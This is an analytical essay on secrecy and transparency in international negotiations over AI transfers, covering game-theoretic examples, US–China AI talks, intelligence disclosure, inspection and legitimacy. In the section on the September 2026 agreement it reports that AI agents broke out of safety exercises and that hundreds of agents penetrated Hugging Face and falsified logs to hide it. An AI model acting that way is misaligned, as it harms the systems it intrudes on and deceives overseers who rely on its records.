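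In *When Institutions Can Hurt You*, Barkin (2015) applied similar reasoning to international organisations, arguing that they can undermine cooperation when the visibility they create gives leaders an opportunity to posture for voters. Scholars usually credit these organisations with helping states cooperate by making their conduct visible to one another. Proposals to put AI transfers under an international body may carry the risk Barkin described, because the openness that reassures other governments may also attract a domestic audience.

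### A worked example

An invented example shows how these considerations fit together. Two states negotiate a transfer worth 10 to them in total. Each negotiator can be moderate or tough, with the following results:

| Negotiators | Chance of agreement | Split if they agree | Expected value to each | Expected joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both moderate | 1 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| One tough, one moderate | 0.8 | 6 to the tough one, 4 to the moderate one | 4.8 and 3.2 | 8 |
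| Both tough | 0.5 | 5 and 5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |

Without an audience, a negotiator does better by being moderate, whatever the other side does. Against a moderate opponent, a moderate negotiator expects 5 and a tough one 4.8, because the tough negotiator's larger share does not make up for the risk of failure. Against a tough opponent, a moderate negotiator expects 3.2 and a tough one 2.5. Both negotiators therefore choose moderation, and they always reach a deal.

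Now suppose the public is watching, and a reputation for toughness is worth 1 to a negotiator, in votes or promotion, whether or not the talks succeed. Against a moderate opponent, toughness then brings 5.8 and moderation brings 5. Against a tough opponent, toughness brings 3.5 and moderation brings 3.2. Both negotiators therefore turn tough, and the expected joint value of the deal falls from 10 to 5. Each negotiator ends up with 3.5, including reputation, instead of the 5 they would have had in private, and neither can do better by switching to moderation alone.

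The damage from negotiating in public depends on how much the audience cares. If a tough reputation is worth less than 0.2, neither side postures. Between 0.2 and 0.7, a side gains from toughness only against a moderate opponent, so one side postures, the other gives way and the joint value is 8. Many talks about AI are technical enough that voters may hardly follow them, and in those cases negotiating in public would do little damage.

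So far the example assumes that the negotiators are honest. Suppose instead there is a chance *q* that they serve private interests and strike a deal that leaves the public worse off by 20, and that open doors would block such a deal. The public's expected gain is then 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*, behind closed doors and 5(1 − *q*) with open doors. Closed doors are better only if *q* is below 0.2, so with these numbers the public should let its negotiators work in private only if it thinks the chance that they are on its side is above 80%.

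The public also has the option that Woodrow Wilson settled on in 1918, of private talks followed by a published text. Suppose governments publish the terms before they take effect, and that legislators, journalists and rivals then catch and stop bad deals with chance 0.8. At *q* = 0.3, the three arrangements compare as follows:

- Closed talks with secret terms: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Open talks: 0.7 × 5 = 3.5
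- Closed talks with published terms: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.8

Even if publication works less well than this, it beats open talks at the same *q* as long as it stops more than about 42% of bad deals. But for chips and weights, publication has to come before the transfer, because afterwards a legislature could only punish the people responsible.

The example leaves out harm to third states, among other things that could change the answer. If each honest deal also imposes a loss of 12 on other countries, then every agreement does more harm than good, and closed doors add to the harm by producing more agreements. This is a realistic worry about a model that finds software flaws, since the recipient's neighbours bear part of the risk.

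Posturing may also return when the terms are published, because negotiators who know that voters will read the text may refuse any clause that looks weak. If posturing returned in full, closed talks with published terms would be worth only 2.3 at *q* = 0.3, less than open talks. The closed talks are worth more only if honest negotiators can still expect more than about 6.7 of the possible 10.

The example also holds *q* fixed, but secret talks may attract people with something to hide. If *q* is 0.1 when the public watches and 0.3 when it doesn't, open talks are worth 4.5 and fully secret ones only 1. Someone who looked only at how honest negotiators are in open talks would then wrongly conclude that secrecy was safe.

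### Favours, leaks and vague agreements

A leader can have a private interest in a deal without being bribed. *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy*, by Malis and Smith, models a more ordinary exchange, in which a leader makes concessions in return for a public show of support from a foreign leader. The support helps the leader politically, while the country gives up what was conceded. If the bargaining is secret, voters see the support but not what the leader conceded to get it.

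Summits offer many opportunities for this. In November 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, broke nearly five decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, days after Washington had tightened controls on China's access to AI chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thought China needed to stop the run of new controls. There is no evidence that Trump gave anything in return. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's chip exports. But a concession might be a licence granted months later, which no published text would mention. The worked example's 0.8 chance of catching bad deals is probably too high for such cases.

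Confidential talks may also leak. If a reputation for toughness is worth 1, a negotiator who puts the chance of a leak at 0.2 or less has no reason to posture. Above 0.2, posturing becomes worthwhile against a moderate opponent, and above 0.7 it is worthwhile against any opponent. The chance of a leak may well exceed 0.2 when delegations are large and ministers brief reporters in the corridor. Participants can also leak selectively, reporting their own firm moments and their opponents' weak ones, as both sides may have done after the dispute over whether Britain asked for an exemption from the June order. An official record of the talks would at least make such claims harder to invent.

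Some closed talks end in "agreement" only because nobody has written down what the parties agreed. Each leader can then describe the deal differently at home. This is sometimes useful, since a vague formula can keep two governments talking until they are ready to settle the details. But in the models, a deal has definite terms that both sides know. Two governments with different ideas of what they promised may get much less than the 10 in the example. If one of them relaxes its precautions because of a promise the other does not think it made, they could even end up worse off than if the talks had openly failed.

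### Tests of the models

Evidence for the first premise, that observed negotiators behave differently, is fairly good. Stasavage found support for his hypotheses in disputes over whether eighteenth-century parliaments should let the public follow their proceedings and, later, whether the European Union's Council of Ministers should deliberate in public. Historical cases like these make the mechanism plausible but don't establish how large its effect is.

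*Looking Tough* (Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton, 1979) tested in the laboratory how an audience affects negotiators. Pairs of people bargained on behalf of constituents, who watched only some of the pairs. The task rewarded negotiators who worked out that they could trade one issue for another. The watched pairs behaved more competitively and reached agreements that were worth less to the two sides combined. The experiment isolates the effect of an audience, but the participants had no careers at stake and no experience of diplomacy.

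*Striking a Pose* (Cross, 2013) found that governments negotiating in the EU Council took more extreme positions when the process was more transparent. This doesn't show that transparency made agreement less likely, because a government can open with an extreme position and compromise later. The setting is closer to a negotiation over AI transfers, but EU governments negotiate with the same partners every week and can trade a loss on one law for a gain on another, which two rivals bargaining over a single transfer often can't do.

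In 1993 most members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the bank had been keeping verbatim transcripts of their meetings, and the committee agreed to publish them after five years. This natural experiment let researchers compare how members talked before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used automated text analysis and found that less experienced members conformed more but also came better prepared.

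The committee sets policy for one country, so this isn't a test of bargaining between states. But it does suggest that people do what they think will impress their audience. A trade negotiator may take a hard line, while junior central bankers seem to have agreed with the chairman and shown their command of the figures. An audience of engineers and security officials might reward a negotiator on AI for being well prepared, in which case publicity would do less harm than the models of posturing predict. Delaying publication by five years didn't prevent the effect, so a promise to publish records of AI talks later might also change what people say in them.

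### The US–China talks on AI

The talks between the United States and China are the hardest test of the argument among the AI cases. The two governments distrust each other, face domestic audiences that expect firmness, and have held nearly all their AI discussions in private. The talks have mostly concerned risk rather than transfers, although Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be a transfer of know-how.

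The first meeting between the American and Chinese governments on AI took place behind closed doors in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no joint statement. American officials said afterwards that they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials said that they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. Both sides postured in these public accounts, even though they had kept the talks private. No second round took place before President Biden left office.

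That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The commitment was definite enough for the White House to include it in its written account of the meeting. It also required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine make that decision.

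Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued such talks partly for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a reason to hold talks even if they never lead to an agreement, but it also gives China a reason to say little. Closing the talks to the public doesn't help with that, because China would be withholding information from the American negotiators themselves.

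The next discussion was part of a trade negotiation on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

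Bessent had made the American proposal public before the leaders met. In Leventoglu and Tarar's model, a leader who makes a public demand like this suffers at home for accepting less. But the demand was modest and would benefit both countries, so making it public probably did more to commit Washington to cooperation than to keep either side from compromising.

The leaders' summit in Washington at first seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States and China would create a regular dialogue, to meet next by November, and a channel to communicate about incidents. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".)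 The White House did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that people involved on the Chinese side said time had been very short, so the two countries would take up specific problems in November. According to the commentary, the governments still had to define a major risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and settle what would happen if one of them failed to report. It warns that the channel must not remain a verbal promise.

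Several American experts thought the remaining difficulties were practical or strategic. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because the United States leads in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. If McGuire is right, posturing was not the main obstacle, and more privacy would not have produced a much better deal.

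There are some signs that privacy helped. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to the incident channel in September while saying in public that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulation, and that same week he told an audience at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The models would predict this combination of a hard public line and a softer private one. But Trump also described the softer position in public, so he may have been telling two audiences what each wanted to hear.

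Confidentiality can't explain why the agreement came in September 2026 and not in 2024, because the 2024 talks in Geneva were also closed and led to much less. By September 2026, the leaders were meeting often and had a trade truce to protect, and AI agents had recently broken out of safety exercises. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had penetrated Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had falsified logs to hide it. Fear of such incidents gave both governments a reason they may not have had two years earlier to want a warning system. Confidentiality may still have been necessary for the agreement.

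The most ambitious claim came from the Shenzhen summit, but it has the least evidence behind it. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems.

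Xi may have accepted the military limit in private and preferred not to bind his armed forces in writing. If so, closed doors allowed a promise he would not have made openly. Alternatively, Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound more specific, since he had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. The public statements fit both explanations. The pledge is vague even in Bessent's version, because a commander could be "involved" by approving a whole operation or by confirming each strike. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The nuclear commitment of 2024 covered far less, but other governments could quote it.

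Outsiders should have been able to check one promise in the September agreement, that the dialogue would meet again by November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, said the two sides had formally confirmed it for the 27th. In early December it was still unclear whether the delegations had met that day.

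## Information that is dangerous or costly to publish

If the American and Chinese governments set up their channel for AI incidents, each will have to tell a rival about failures in its own country's systems. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a power company. A full report would describe the flaw the agent exploited, how the government found out, how the developer's system works, and perhaps that officials had ignored a warning. Publishing each detail would harm different people, and a government that calls the whole report "too sensitive" could be objecting to the release of any of these details.

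### Whom release would harm

Publishing technical detail that spreads a capability, such as a working exploit, endangers everyone who runs the affected software, including people in countries that had no part in the transfer. This is the best reason for secrecy, but it usually expires, because an exploit loses most of its value once defenders have repaired the flaw. It also depends on nobody else finding the flaw. If a freely available model can find it in an afternoon, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it.

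Weights are a harder case because no later fix can make a published model harmless. Moonshot AI seems to have accepted this when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking-related content from the training data and said it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. It still beat its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the spread of the capability but did not stop it.

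Publishing intelligence can harm its source. An informant may go to prison or die, and a target that learns how it was watched will change its habits. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2020) describe how Germany released drone photographs of mass graves during the wars in Yugoslavia. The photographs alerted Serbian leaders, whose forces returned to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. After the United States published its pictures of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, an internal memorandum the next year concluded that the Soviets would now know which mistakes to avoid.

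Publishing company secrets mostly harms the firm and its investors. A competitor can copy a method or undercut a price. Disclosure can also hurt a sound company, as when depositors misread a healthy bank's loan book and withdraw their money. The case for secrecy is weaker here because the harm is mainly financial, and a government can decide that the public's need outweighs it. In AI, though, a training method is often both a company secret and dangerous know-how.

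Officials' embarrassment over their own mistakes cannot justify secrecy, because officials who can hide their mistakes have less reason to avoid them.

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson complicate this last point by arguing that publicising violations of a rule can weaken it, because doing so shows how common violations are and makes them look more threatening to other states. Drawing on nuclear non-proliferation, they argue that enforcers who understand this danger publicise violations selectively. If it came out that a dozen states had broken their promises about how they would use an AI model, others might stop keeping theirs. Disclosure would then harm the rule itself, beyond causing embarrassment. But an official who wants to keep the violations secret may also be shielding an ally, which is a reason to let somebody else decide whether to publish.

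### How one claim can cover for another

Outsiders can rarely check a claim that information is sensitive, because they would need to see the information to do so. Around 2000, the European Union accused South Korea of unfairly helping its shipbuilders. South Korea refused to supply input cost figures that were essential to settling the dispute, saying that disclosure would put its firms at a disadvantage. Carnegie and Carson note that the EU and other governments could not tell whether South Korea was protecting real commercial secrets or hiding evidence against itself. It could have been doing both, since the same figures might have helped rival shipyards and proved the EU's case.

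AI gives governments and companies many opportunities to misuse secrecy. A government that restricts a model can refuse to give reasons because they would describe a weakness in the safeguards, but its silence would also hide weak analysis or a political grudge. Outsiders could not tell which of these was behind the unexplained directive of June 2026. A developer can hide bad test results by calling them a trade secret, and an intelligence service can hide its lack of sources by claiming that it must protect them.

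When deciding whether to publish information, it helps to ask who its release would harm, how, and until when. An official who still cites the danger of an exploit after everyone has repaired the flaw is probably protecting something else. Intelligence sources may need protection for decades, but a two-year-old training method probably needs much less because algorithms improve so fast. It also helps to ask whether the sensitive part can go into a classified annex so that the rest can be published.

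### The disclosure dilemma

A state may want to share intelligence but risk revealing how it got it. Suppose British intelligence intercepts a call and learns that a buyer of American chips has broken its promises by letting a military laboratory use them. Telling other governments would help them act against the buyer, but it might also reveal that Britain had intercepted the call.

Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. It arises only when a state would both gain from informing others about a violation (an "incrimination benefit") and lose when people change their behaviour in response (an "adaptation cost"). In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries prevent and punish the programme, but they kept the information to themselves.

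Publishing a conclusion without its source often fails, because an inspector or a judge needs the details to act, and because everyone knows that the accusing state has an interest in the outcome. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* describes how American leaders faced this problem when they accused Russia of unreported nuclear tests and Iran of attacking oil tankers. They could expose their sources, or protect them and make the accusations harder to believe.

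A leaked document can have the same weakness. In 2012 the Associated Press published a page of Iranian calculations about the yield of a nuclear weapon. The magazine Foreign Policy (2012) argued that the page could not strengthen the case against Iran because outsiders knew too little about its origin.

Sharing intelligence only with close allies protects the source better but persuades too few governments. As Carnegie and Carson point out, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but may need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to act against it.

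### International bodies that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson propose giving the information to an international body that can keep it secret, check it and publish only its conclusions. Their main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes to make sure that states are not using them to build weapons. The agency used to concentrate on verifying members' reports on their own activities. After the discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in the early 1990s, it began to accept intelligence from members about one another, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in Ethics & International Affairs.

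From Carnegie and Carson's account, such a body handles a secret roughly as follows:

1. A member state's intelligence officers brief a few chosen officials in person, or send files over a secure connection.
2. The body grades the material by sensitivity, locks it in a safe or on a separate computer system, and lets only listed staff see it. It punishes anyone who leaks.
3. Its own specialists compare the claim with inspection results, public sources and whatever other states have supplied. The IAEA hired experts in satellite imagery partly for this work.
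4. If the claim looks credible, inspectors use it to decide where to go next. What they find there is the body's own evidence, which it can share without exposing the original tip.
5. The body reports its conclusions to all its members and leaves out the details that would identify the source.

The fourth step is especially valuable. American intelligence led the IAEA to insist on visiting additional sites in Iran, and a government that distrusted the United States could then consider what the inspectors had seen. AI has no comparable international inspectorate. A new inspectorate that could receive secrets but not visit data centres would have to weigh one government's claims against another's.

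Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concluded that sharing intelligence with international inspectors is risky for both the inspectors and the national agencies that supply it, but that arms control agreements cannot be verified effectively without such sharing. A national agency may lose a source, and inspectors may lose their reputation for independence if a tip turns out to be false. States could in theory avoid this by letting the international body do its own spying, but few would create a spy service that might one day be used against them.

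Carnegie and Carson collected data on 106 international organisations and found that almost half had some process for handling sensitive information confidentially. The International Monetary Fund, for example, sorts sensitive banking documents into three tiers. The count shows that states want such systems, but to learn whether they work, Carnegie and Carson had to look at what happened when organisations adopted them.

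To test their theory on nuclear proliferation, Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, assembled new data on intelligence that states gave to the IAEA and analysed every known case of proliferation. After the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing follows fairly directly from the theory, but the drop in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to confidentiality, because the reforms came as the Cold War ended and the agency's inspectors gained wider powers in the same decade.

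The trade test in the book's chapter *International Trade* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) used new data on what governments told the World Trade Organization. Reforms that protected business secrets led governments to supply more of them, and trade cooperation grew in the industries where such secrets matter. This is somewhat better evidence that confidentiality itself helped, since a general boom in trade would not favour those industries in particular.

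The United States helped create and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but withheld intelligence that linked senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, American officials handed over important evidence, which helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Political pressure to convict him was also growing, so the new rules may be only part of the explanation.

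These systems do leak. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its files. He still thought the system useful because it kept everyone else out. That is less reassuring for a body that stores AI exploits, since the states most likely to break in are also the best able to use what they find. Such a body would do better to receive evidence that a model is dangerous without keeping the exploits.

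States also choose which intelligence to share with an inspection body, so they can steer its attention. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and *Briefly Noted* reports that, as a result, the agency has scrutinised American adversaries such as Iran more closely than allies such as Pakistan. An AI inspectorate that relied on American intelligence would probably learn a lot about China's laboratories but little about those of American allies.

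### When inspection reveals too much

A state that submits to inspection also risks exposing its own secrets. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promises, but what they see may help an enemy defeat it. When no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

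Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off between verification and security in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. These three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, inspections thorough enough to prove that the country had disarmed could also have shown its enemies where to strike.

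This example uses invented numbers. A state receives a model and promises to use it only for defence. If it cheats, it gains 4 if nobody notices and loses 6 if inspectors catch it, so it will keep its promise only if the chance of detection, *p*, is above 0.4. The deal is worth 3 to the state, but it loses 5*p* from the secrets that inspection exposes. It will accept inspection only up to *p* = 0.6, so the parties can agree on a value between 0.4 and 0.6. If inspection exposes twice as much, the state loses 10*p* and will accept no more than 0.3. That is too low to deter cheating, so no workable deal exists.

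What inspectors would need to see depends on the kind of transfer:

| Transfer | Promise to check | What an inspector must see | What this gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served access | Only approved people use the model, and not for attacks | Account records and samples of users' requests | Users' secrets, including flaws they have not yet repaired |
| Pre-release testing | The developer releases the same model that it submitted | The model during testing and again at release | Its abilities and weak points, and the testers' methods |
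| Chips | The chips stay at the agreed site, and nobody uses them for forbidden training | Serial numbers, and records of what the chips ran | The site's capacity and security, and its customers' work |
| Weights | The recipient does not copy, alter or pass on the model | Every machine that could hold a copy | Much of the recipient's computing, including military systems |

Counting chips reveals fairly little, but checking what they are doing reveals much more. Model weights are the hardest to verify, because copying a file leaves the original in place and no inspection could prove that nobody had copied it. With served access, the producer state's firm may already hold the records an inspector would want. A British ministry that uses an American company's model to search its network for flaws reveals those flaws to the company, even if no inspection ever takes place.

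Cooperation can also spread the capability it is meant to control. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), an Oxford-led study, considers four risks of joint safety research. The research may advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to plant something harmful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that verification research and writing shared protocols are better suited to cooperation than shared infrastructure or joint work on evaluating models. This is expert judgement, since rivals have done too little joint safety research for anyone to measure the harm.

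Evaluation is risky because testers have to find the most a model can do, and the techniques for doing so can also improve the model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, raised performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A good test of hacking ability also gives anyone training a hacking model a score to aim for. A shared definition of an AI incident, by contrast, contains mostly what both sides already know. By this reasoning, the exchange of testing methods that Scott Bessent expected between Washington and Beijing is riskier than the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September.

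Verifying an agreement can also reveal sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware, that hardware's weaknesses and the security systems around it. A rival that helped design the verification tools could also hide a backdoor in them and later use it to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, so making the tools public would make an agreement safer.

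Governments have sometimes limited what they reveal to each other. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The AI equivalent might be a device attached to a chip that reports how much computing the chip has done and nothing about the work itself. In the invented example, such a device would bring the cost of inspection back towards 5*p* and make a deal possible again.

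### The case for publishing almost everything

Some people think secret AI research is more dangerous than the spread of its results. A proposal called total research transparency would make nearly all frontier research public at once, including code, algorithms, experiments and training runs. It is part of a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development under an agreement that each could verify without trusting the other.

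Researchers would do this work in data centres that both governments monitor. The weights, some training data and a small amount of other sensitive material would stay inside, and anyone could ask for the rest. All outgoing information would pass through a link limited to about one megabyte per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything sent. At that rate, a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about 32 days to send at one byte per parameter. The limit alone would not protect the weights, but a thief would have to go unnoticed for that long while everyone could read the traffic.

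The main argument for the proposal is that it would help governments judge which algorithms are too dangerous to allow and whether a developer's evidence of safety is sound. If the research is secret, the only experts who understand the latest systems work for the companies the government is trying to regulate. Showing the evidence to academics and rival firms would help, but the government would still choose who sees it. If everyone can see it, anyone can point out a mistake, and many more researchers can work on making the systems safe.

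Publication would also check abuses of power. A company or government could secretly train a widely used model to favour its own interests, and a public record of the training would make this much harder to hide. If a developer complained that a regulator was persecuting it, courts and voters could judge from the evidence who was being reasonable. A state that wanted to cheat on the agreement would have to deceive everyone who might read the records, instead of a few overworked auditors. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if their competitors could see it the same day.

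Supporters of the proposal accept that it would spread know-how. They guess, very roughly, that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to outsiders. That would fall to 47% if researchers worked inside secure sites and auditors published redacted reports, and to 14% if nobody could leave the sites. They also worry that companies would avoid studying their own models' misbehaviour if they could not hide the results. They expect leading developers and much of the US government to oppose the proposal.

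If those guesses are even roughly right, ordinary secrecy protects algorithms poorly, and publishing them does less harm than it first appears. But the plan assumes that both governments already monitor the large data centres, which would make it hard for a state to use a new algorithm on a large scale without detection. No agreement on such monitoring exists in 2026. Until one does, publishing the best training methods would help anyone with enough chips, including states that a producer has refused to supply.

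The argument about decisions is stronger, because it applies to any government that relies on developers for its information. It also supports publishing evidence about what models do, even where their algorithms stay private. Both sides want to keep the weights secret, so they disagree mainly about know-how, where a company's commercial interest is hardest to separate from public safety.

### What AISI and CAISI published about Kimi K3

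The British and American testing bodies have shown that they can publish results without releasing a dangerous tool. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the two bodies published their joint findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). This gave defenders a few days' warning of what anyone with enough hardware would soon be able to run.

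In one test, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, models tried to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, into working exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks. The other test, the simulated attack on a company network, had 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

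The assessment also disclosed its limits. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is not with the models customers use, and that Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark. These details help readers judge how far to trust the numbers without explaining how to write an exploit. UK AISI takes the same approach elsewhere, describing its tests by type and difficulty, for instance as narrow tasks at four levels or as attacks on simulated networks.

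This was a politically easy case, however, because the first assessment CAISI published after the halt in June put American models well ahead of a Chinese one. That resembles the selective disclosure Carnegie and Carson describe at the IAEA. But AISI later published its Zero Energy results on two OpenAI models in much the same form.

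## Legitimacy and the duty to give reasons in public

AISI and CAISI told the public what Kimi K3 could do. People who live with the consequences of a transfer may also want to know why a government allowed it. Whether the government owes them an explanation is a question of legitimacy, a word with at least three senses.

### Three senses of legitimacy

People may call a decision legitimate because the public accepts it, because officials followed the proper procedure, or because it had good results.

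Suppose a minister in a producer state secretly gives a friendly country's electricity company six months of access to a model that finds software flaws, without first consulting the foreign ministry as the law requires. The company repairs 400 flaws and nobody misuses the model. When a newspaper reveals the transfer a year later, two-thirds of voters approve. The transfer had good results and public acceptance, but the procedure was improper. If the minister had consulted the foreign ministry and an engineer at the company had then sold the flaws to criminals, the procedure would have been proper and the results bad. Even with proper procedure and good results, voters might still have been furious that nobody told them.

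Voters had not heard of the transfer until the newspaper story, so they could neither accept nor reject it. A calm public is therefore no evidence that people would approve of what their government does in secret.

None of these senses settles whether the minister owed an explanation to the people whose electricity was at stake.

### An argument against secret transfers

The case that the minister did owe one has three premises:

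1. A state owes a justification to the people it exposes to a serious risk.
2. People cannot assess a justification that they cannot see.
3. A secret transfer exposes people to a serious risk and hides the justification from them.

A secret transfer therefore wrongs those people even if it turns out well, much as a surgeon wrongs a conscious patient by operating without asking, even if the operation succeeds.

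One objection is that many risks are too small to need a justification. Governments impose small risks all the time, for example by allowing more lorries on the roads, and nobody expects them to justify each one. Suppose a transfer adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that attackers will black out a country of 50 million people. Any one resident has more reason to worry about ordinary power cuts. But the blackout would affect all 50 million at once, and a government that made 200 such transfers would run about a 2% risk of causing at least one. The case for requiring public reasons is therefore weak for a single low-risk transfer but stronger for a policy of making many.

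Another objection is that elected representatives can assess the justification on the public's behalf, as they already do for spying and military plans. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches secret government through what philosophers call the content-independence of authority, which means that people can have reason to go along with a decision because of who made it, whatever the decision is. Most drivers, for example, stop for a police officer without hearing why. If democratic authority works like this, citizens may have reason to accept a secret decision by the right body without knowing the reasons for it.

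Citizens would still need to know that the right body had made the decision, which was hard to establish after the White House's request about AISI in September 2026. Delegating scrutiny to legislators also does nothing for people abroad. A transfer may endanger the recipient's neighbours, who did not elect those legislators.

The most serious objection is that publishing some reasons would create the danger they describe. A state may transfer a capability because an ally's electricity grid runs on badly flawed software, and saying so publicly would invite an attack. This objection defeats the argument as it stands. But the state could often safely give a general reason at once, such as helping an ally to protect its infrastructure, and it should give the full reason after the ally has repaired the software, when most of the danger has passed.

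A secret transfer wrongs the people it seriously endangers unless publishing the justification would do serious harm. Even then, the government owes them as much of the justification as it can safely give, as soon as it can. Someone still has to judge what is safe to disclose, and the officials who made the transfer will be tempted to delay.

### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, could not be made public without defeating the action's purpose. If a plan can succeed only in secret because everyone would oppose it if they knew, Kant took the need for secrecy as a sign that the plan threatens everyone with injustice.

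Kant gave three examples of states whose plans would fail if they announced them. The first makes promises but privately reserves the right to break them when its survival is at stake, and other states would refuse to ally with it if they knew. The second means to attack a growing neighbour that has done it no harm, and the neighbour would strike first. The third means to annex a small state that divides its territory, and other states would unite against it. A producer state that assures its allies of lasting access to a model, while privately intending to withdraw it whenever convenient, resembles Kant's first example. If it published that intention, the allies would stop relying on the model.

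The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant's publicity test is hypothetical. Officials need only ask whether the maxim behind a plan could survive publication, so a plan may pass the test and remain secret. Passing also doesn't prove that a plan is just. Kant noted that a state with clearly superior power has no need to hide its plans, even unjust ones.

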